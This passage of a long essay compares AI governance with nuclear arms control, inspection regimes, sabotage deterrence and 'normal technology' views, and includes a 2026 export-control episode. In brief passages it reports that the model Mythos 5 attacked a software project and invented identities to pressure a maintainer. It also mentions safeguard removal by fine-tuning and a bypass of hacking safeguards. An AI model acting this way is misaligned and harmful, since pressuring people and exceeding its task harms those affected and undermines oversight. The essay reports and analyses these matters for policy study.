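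Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined". Both governments kept building during the talks, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda, so Baruch's changes alone do not explain the failure. But any AI version would raise the same dispute over who gives up what first. If American companies kept their best models until inspectors had finished surveying Chinese data centres, Beijing could raise the same objection Gromyko did. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

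An international authority that owned the largest data centres would address the difficulty Oppenheimer's group started with. From outside, a company training a medical assistant looks much like one training a hacking tool, but an authority that owned the data centres would not have to guess. The current owners would resist, however, because AI is already a large business, whereas in 1946 there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that the radical proposals of the 1940s followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities. Still, influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up its nuclear monopoly, which few would have predicted.

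### Inspectors and secret sites

The arrangement that lasted was weaker. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to oversee such bargains, but it never owned the world's uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain to most of the world. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire any and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology.

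Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons worked better than many people expected. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow as costs fell. Nine states have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason, because American and Soviet pressure on allies also mattered. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme partly backfired. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons.

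*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspections work. A state declares where all its nuclear material is and how much it has. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, check the layout of the plant and install surveillance equipment. If the accounts don't balance, some material may have gone into a weapon. This bookkeeping is useful because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one.

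Good records at declared sites don't show whether a state has secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection because the early system concentrated on what states had declared. Governments then strengthened the system by giving inspectors wider access and making more use of tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version, though only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations while such systems were in force. The IAEA also can't punish violators. It can only report violations to governments and the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

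Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have all pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. Most of the studies in Hatz's review that consider the idea express doubts about it. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue that governments can trace and measure nuclear material in a way that has no equivalent for AI. Six differences matter most for anyone who wants to copy nuclear controls.

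| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make | Advanced chips and data centres; few companies make the chips, but better methods reduce the number a developer needs |
| Ease of copying | A state has to build every bomb | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them almost for free |
| Detectability | Radiation, large plants and test explosions give programmes away | Big data centres are easy to see, but the work their chips are doing is not |
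| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine, with separate steps needed to make a weapon | Used across the economy; one model can help a chemist or a poisoner |
| Who builds them | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree about which dangers are serious |

Several of these differences come from *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), which counts 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The paper overstates how easily civilian and military nuclear work can be separated when it says that reprocessing spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to supply its power stations. Countries have also argued for decades about whether Iran's enrichment plants were civilian. Even so, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and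 they have no comparable measure for an AI model.

### Chips in the place of uranium

Because software is hard to inspect, many researchers propose controlling the hardware instead. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A few governments acting together could therefore decide who gets the chips, much as nuclear suppliers decide who gets enriched uranium.

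Baker thinks inspectors could also verify how countries use the chips they have. He builds on a 2023 scheme by Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner gives inspectors a record of the training run, and they check whether the fingerprints match it. The aim is to confirm that a company followed the rules without showing inspectors its data or finished model.

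Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of registered chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a company uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for such a run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the company. But sampling can't catch the company if the 10,000 chips are in an undeclared warehouse. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, and chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

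For each major obstacle to verification, Baker looks for a nuclear arrangement that overcame one at least as hard. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Inspecting data centres might cost no more than the nuclear inspections that states already accept. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones, so an incomplete system for chips would be worth starting. These controls depend on "certain preparations", including secure hardware that engineers have yet to develop at an acceptable price. Baker answers the claim that verification is impossible in principle well. He is less convincing on whether states would want verification, and he concedes that they may accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Close inspection would also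 require more surveillance of computing, which has its own dangers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) attack the whole approach most directly, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, chips don't qualify. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model every year, a model that took 10,000 chips would take about 300 after five years. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, so the IAEA's threshold goes out of date much more slowly than a computing threshold would.

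Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. They accept that export controls can buy time but deny that they can stop a technology from spreading. How much a delay helps depends on the danger. In a race between two states, a year may matter a great deal, since each side cares about being ahead. Delay matters much less if the fear is that terrorists will use a model to design a virus, because a model good enough for that will remain good enough after better ones exist.

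Copying makes that second problem worse. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only one generation behind the best are available to download, and that a little more training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Chip controls affect who can create such a model but do little to limit who can use it once its files are public.

The critics would therefore regulate conduct. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies limited dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, and to a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The pledge is mixed evidence for this approach, because American officials were accusing China of breaking it within a few years. Such agreements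 can restrain a government that cares about its reputation or expects the other side to reciprocate, but they were not designed for a small group that cares about neither, or for an AI system acting against its owner's wishes.

Hatz would count much of this criticism as a benefit of the nuclear comparison. If the IAEA's methods won't work on software, studying the agency lets governments find that out before they spend ten years copying it. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, reject the analogy but use it carefully. They ask what made nuclear controls work, identify a scarce material and a shared fear, and then look for both in AI.

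This defence treats a good fit and a bad fit as successes, so nothing could count against the comparison. The defence does hold for researchers, who can examine a case and drop it. Policymakers have less time, and Horowitz and Kahn object on practical grounds that working on an "IAEA for AI" diverts effort from measures more likely to work. On the evidence so far, an inspection agency for AI in general looks like a poor idea. A narrower agency that counted advanced chips and checked the largest training runs seems feasible as long as those runs need so many chips.

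### Deterrence by sabotage

Inspection needs some consent from the country being inspected, but the deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes could start without any. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

MAIM is supposed to work in stages. Each major power spies on its rivals' AI projects. If one power seems close to superintelligence, the others warn it and then interfere, at first secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that fails, they move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. No government would try to race ahead alone because it would expect this response. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest trigger would be an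 "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, and security at most AI companies is lax. They hope the threat would eventually push states to agree to limits and inspections.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it would strike before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is better, but an earlier strike of this kind may have backfired. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret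 weapons programme that had previously been half-hearted. Iraq came close to a bomb in the following decade.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a problem with using the threat of sabotage to deter AI projects. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government and sabotage works nine times in ten. Trying is then worth 10 on average, before costs, while giving up is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if the attempt costs more than 10. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, stood to lose its cities, so even a small chance of retaliation was frightening.

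Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attempt would burden the government, which would have to protect its data centres and face growing hostility. They add that even if MAIM does not prevent superintelligence, it can still be useful by slowing it down and steering governments away from the riskiest methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as promising, but considers it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

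MAIM also requires states to observe a rival's progress well enough to know what to sabotage. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that they will struggle to do so. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show whether the computers in a data centre are answering customers' questions or designing more advanced AI. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a mistaken attack is more likely if governments have made attacking their policy.

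*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws the opposite advice from what steadied the superpowers' rivalry, and recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Both positions have Cold War precedents. Submarines made nuclear forces harder to destroy, while a 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that cities stayed vulnerable. Nuclear history can't show whether an AI data centre is more like a nuclear force or a city.

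One advantage of MAIM over the other nuclear remedies is that it accounts for loss of control. A state could sabotage a reckless project without proving that anyone meant harm. But sabotage works only before control is lost. Bombing the building where engineers trained a system would achieve little once the system had copied itself elsewhere.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried something close to a weapons control on AI models already on sale. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls.

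According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access the models. Researchers at another American company had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The Commerce Department cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

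Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it responded to the US government's letter by shutting off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the method it had seen demonstrated exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and both models were back the next day.

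This worked faster than anything the IAEA has done. One official withdrew a technology from users worldwide within hours, without a treaty or an inspector. It also shows a gap in the critics' argument. Horowitz and Kahn look for something scarce that governments can withhold and consider only chips, but governments can also withhold access to a closed model. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and its customers never had the files. As long as a model is kept this way, it is easier to recall than uranium.

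The same fact limits the method. If Anthropic had published the files, nobody could have recalled them, and Lutnick could not have sent such a letter to a company in Beijing. The method worked in June because a government had authority over a firm on its own territory, which is very different from non-proliferation between states.

The control was also poorly targeted. Export law treats foreigners and Americans differently, and uranium suppliers can usually tell who their customers are. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans, including people who used the models to find and fix security flaws.

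Lawyers doubted that the law allowed this. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (Just Security, 2026) explains that Congress authorized the department to send such private letters about exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and that officials have often used them to block sales of chip technology to China. Using one to cut off every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to.

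A source in the technology industry told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. Britain faced a similar problem in 1946, when Congress passed the McMahon Act and cut it off from American nuclear secrets, even though it had been a partner in the wartime bomb project. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The June order offered other countries nothing in return, unlike the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

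The episode provides the least evidence about loss of control. Lutnick's letter was meant to keep a capable tool away from hostile users. Mythos 5 attacked a software project in July, after the controls had ended. If the order had still applied, the UK AI Security Institute, as part of a foreign government, would have needed an American licence to run its test. The order might then have prevented the attack, but only by denying access to the people who discovered how the model behaves.

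In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein similarly argued that the government had enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised a framework for advanced models in early August and declined to publish it. AI companies had no published threshold for which abilities would bring another letter, whereas a country that signs up to nuclear inspections knows how much plutonium will bring questions from the IAEA.

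## The view that both comparisons mislead

Some writers reject both analogies and would compare AI with something more ordinary. They object that AI is a general technology, whereas the panopticon analogy suggests it has a single use and the nuclear analogy a single effect. Software that can read a million files might help the police find dissidents, but hospitals and tax offices could also use it on their own files.

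Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but which they call "normal" because people stayed in control of them and had decades to adapt. They list mass surveillance as one of eleven large-scale harms, along with job losses, inequality and the decline of the free press.

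Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, because the country that had an accident would suffer most of the damage. This claim about damage is only roughly true, since fallout from Chernobyl led Britain to restrict sheep farming for 26 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons largely because of military rivalry, so the two sides hardly address each other's arguments on that subject.

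Someone can reject the nuclear comparison and still think AI is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, says in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) that AI differs from nuclear weapons because its risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. It still warns that some future systems may be uncontrollable.

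### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People and firms then adopt the product. Diffusion is the wider process in which its use spreads and organisations restructure around it. The economic effects come mainly with diffusion, so a laboratory breakthrough may change very little for years.

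Their main example comes from the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Many factory owners had simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

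Diffusion is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. To show why caution is sensible, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that doctors haven't noticed yet.

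This is better evidence that AI spreads slowly than that its harms arrive slowly. Police forces that score people on their risk of offending can put someone under suspicion without the latest AI.

The essay also cites a study of Americans' use of generative AI in August 2024. About 40% of adults had used it, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an assisted hour was about a quarter more productive. At that rate, productivity would rise by 10% if people used AI for 40% of their working hours, even if the models never improved.

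### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. In their example of email fraud, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Spam filters and browser warnings work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

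They reject non-proliferation partly because it would be hard to enforce, as Horowitz and Kahn also argue. But they think it would be dangerous even if it worked. If licensing left a handful of companies supplying everyone, a flaw in one model would expose every business that relied on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have enough access to study the models' safety properly.

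Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Releasing models openly would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote such measures cautiously and to be ready to change course, though that would come too late for any model already released.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs, since American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but he was much more worried than they were about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answered that their view of misuse had never depended on slow diffusion. A company has to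 reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

The argument from the forty years of electrification offers no reassurance about terrorism. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on misuse comes mostly from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Biology is a harder case, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed as quickly as those in software. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the difficulty of obtaining materials and practical skill, and on better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

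They concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have invested too little in resilience. They also accept that restricting access to the best models can gain a few months at most. In their view, an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market a month later did all three.

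### Markets, bureaucracies and library catalogues

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, also rejects comparisons with steam and electric power. It argues that large models will have markedly different effects because they reorganise information that people have produced. It compares them instead to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and library catalogues. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, described language models on his website as "a new form of information retrieval" more than as minds.

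On this view, a language model summarises text much as a price summarises market conditions or a census category summarises people. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, shoppers see a higher price and buy less coffee without knowing about the frost. The price summarises an enormous number of facts and discards nearly all of them. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

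Since every summary leaves something out, people have reason to fight over what it keeps. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell, another of the four, develop this point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) with an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders there sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, learned to mix good grain with worse so that the blend barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking system was costing them money. People whom an AI system treats badly may find it even harder to explain how, because engineers often can't say what the model's internal categories mean.

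Farrell and colleagues therefore ask who owns the models and who can organise against those owners. Publishers and writers have always needed each other but disagreed about how to divide the money, and the researchers expect a few companies with very large models to be in a strong position to take most of it. Earlier societies responded to such problems with libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, which people had to campaign for and keep revising.

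The risks that follow from this comparison are mostly failures of information. Statistical models do best on common cases and worst on rare ones, so an official who depends on them may miss whatever is new. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvest. The central government then took too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved. An AI system trained on those statistics would have repeated the false figures.

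For the same reason, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI gives a government the inspector's clear view. It may let officials combine records scattered across many offices, but every record is already a simplification. They call the result a "cockeyed synopticon", using "synopticon" to mean a way of viewing many records together, rather than the many watching the few, as Mathiesen used it. In dictatorships, people too frightened to show dissent also leave few examples from which software could learn to predict it.

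Surveillance can still do harm when its information is bad. The police platform in Xinjiang flagged people for trivial reasons, and officials still sent thousands of them to camps. Police can also suppress dissent without predicting it. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition weakened protests in China. An inspector who sees badly may be worse for the inmates than one who sees well, because behaving well no longer protects them.

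The comparison is weakest on what AI systems do on their own. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues are. Sixteen months later, Mythos 5 invented several identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, which a card catalogue cannot do. The argument about ownership and lost information still holds, since an agent can also act on a poor summary. But anyone worried about loss of control will learn little from the history of catalogues.

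### Freelance projects and office work in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that standard tests exaggerate AI's usefulness, because a model can pass the bar exam without being able to practise law. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, presents a more realistic test. Its 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

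The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

Adoption can speed up abruptly when AI becomes good enough to be worth trying. The average project cost $633. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a person if it fails, and the AI is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI saves about $16 on average, which would hardly pay for checking its work. At 41.3%, it saves about $261, minus the cost of checking and of running the AI. Many clients who had no reason to use an agent in 2025 would therefore have had a reason a year later.

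The result is evidence against the view that the abilities themselves would improve slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. It is a weaker test of diffusion, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people and made sure that each brief contained everything needed to do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay in diffusion to come from knowledge that nobody in an organisation has written down, and from the need to change how colleagues work together.

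The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which used tasks from its own staff's work. None of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

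These findings are compatible, because a client buying one animation needs a single good result, while an employer needs dependable work every week. Epoch's result supports what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. The two have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Still, Epoch is a single employer, and an average of 82% suggests that the gap could close soon. Neither result measures how far AI has spread through the economy. The growth and employment figures in the exchange with Thompson are a better measure, and they looked normal, but they date from six months before Fable 5.2.

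Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do and people are already near the limit. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Bots have not yet beaten teams of professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots, whereas the professionals led by 20 points in spring 2025. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already near the limit, the bots should now stop gaining.

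Their claim about misaligned AI has held up less well. They argued that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Mythos 5 was already on sale when it attacked a real software project, so earlier testing hadn't prevented the behaviour or kept the model off the market. What happened next fits their view better, because people stopped the model and studied what had gone wrong.

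### One precedent or several

A stronger objection is that people who settle on a single precedent tend to become too sure of it, as Johnson's advisers did with Korea. This applies to electricity as much as to the prison and the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there is "no useful reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to work out a probability. Yet they use past technologies to predict that change will be slow. This is partly defensible, because history contains many cases of firms adopting new machines and none of machines escaping human control. But that history gives them better grounds for predicting adoption than for dismissing loss of control.

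Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered some critics of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter of the same name. They found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had drawn people to the essay, since one product shouldn't change anyone's view of the next few decades. By the same reasoning, one impressive score for Fable 5.2 shouldn't turn people against it. This is reasonable, but people who discount both good and bad news will be slow to notice if they have chosen the wrong precedent. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because readers would like it to be true. The essay could still be right, but its appeal is a good reason to check a comforting comparison as carefully as a frightening one.

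People will compare anything new with what they already know, so giving up precedents altogether is unrealistic. It is better to use several. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested something like this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007) by asking experts to predict how real conflicts had ended. Experts working without a method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When experts had to list analogies, rate how similar each was and match the outcomes, accuracy rose to 46%. It reached 60% among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so the extra analogies may not explain all of the improvement.

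*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses a different historical analogy for each of three concerns about AI: nuclear technology for irreversible harm, the Industrial Revolution for work and wages, and the history of computing for the way a few companies come to dominate a market while everyone uses their products. This lets someone worry about a catastrophe and about falling wages without having to find a single analogy for both.

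Several precedents can still share a bias. Makrehchi lists precedents from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that societies eventually absorbed every great disruption. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. European states absorbed it, but most of the indigenous population of the Americas died. When the survivors' descendants choose the precedents, disruption will look more manageable than it was.

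## Whether the danger is one sudden event or a gradual loss of control over society

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to imagine a sudden catastrophe, like the destruction of Hiroshima in one morning, while people who compare it to the panopticon imagine power building up over years. The two groups need not disagree about how bad AI could be, because a slow process can destroy a society as thoroughly as a sudden one. After 1492, indigenous people in the Americas died over more than a century, in many separate epidemics and wars and under forced labour.

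Researchers define existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under that definition, a world in which people survive but have no say over the future could also count as an existential catastrophe.

### Kasirzadeh's two pathways

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One is decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event. Toby Ord, for example, has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh illustrates decisive risk with a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which help it acquire factories and power stations, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

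An accumulative risk arises when different AI systems cause smaller harms in different parts of society, and these harms make one another worse. For example, a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Society gradually becomes less able to recover from shocks, until one causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media has made it hard to tell what is true, and people censor themselves because they assume that AI is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

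The story is less gradual than the hypothesis it illustrates. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the simultaneous blackouts on three continents in the story would be a disaster even for a healthy one. This makes it hard to tell how much the years of erosion contributed to the collapse.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years.

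Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, assume uninterrupted technological progress. In her 2040 scenario, rival blocs have broken up world trade, but the most advanced chips depend on factories and machines in several countries. Such a society might lose the ability to build better AI before the damage became irreversible.

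Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need different remedies. For decisive risks she recommends centralised controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would watch for critical thresholds, but she leaves identifying the thresholds to later work. Until that is done, a regulator might see the harms growing without knowing when to intervene.

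### The nuclear-winter comparison

In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter, a gradual danger, more than nuclear war. They were responding to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. In their view, comparing AI with the immediate effects of nuclear weapons encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

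According to *The forgotten threat of nuclear winter*, the explosions and fires of a nuclear war would send vast amounts of smoke and soot into the air. The smoke would block sunlight, and crops would fail. Even a war using only part of the world's arsenal could kill hundreds of millions of people outside the conflict zone, most of them by starvation. Scientists worked this out only in the early 1980s, after nearly four decades of worrying mainly about blast and radiation.

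Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI is already disrupting society in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation spreads distrust and social media algorithms increase polarisation. Their comparison is useful because it draws attention to people far from the original decision and to effects that experts may at first overlook. It explains causes less well, because nuclear winter starts when somebody launches weapons, whereas distrust can grow without any comparable event. Physicists also have better models of how smoke cools the air than anyone has of how false news weakens a democracy.

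Even the physical threshold is uncertain. In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether some nuclear wars are too small to trigger an irreversible nuclear winter, and whether studying such wars might make leaders more willing to fight them. A small nuclear war could also escalate past any safe limit. Similarly, a government that tolerates AI's smaller harms because they seem to fall below some threshold may be wrong about where that threshold is, and the harms could grow past it.

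The same catastrophe can have both sudden and gradual stages. Nuclear winter is slow starvation caused by a sudden war, while in Kasirzadeh's scenario, slow decay leads to a sudden collapse.

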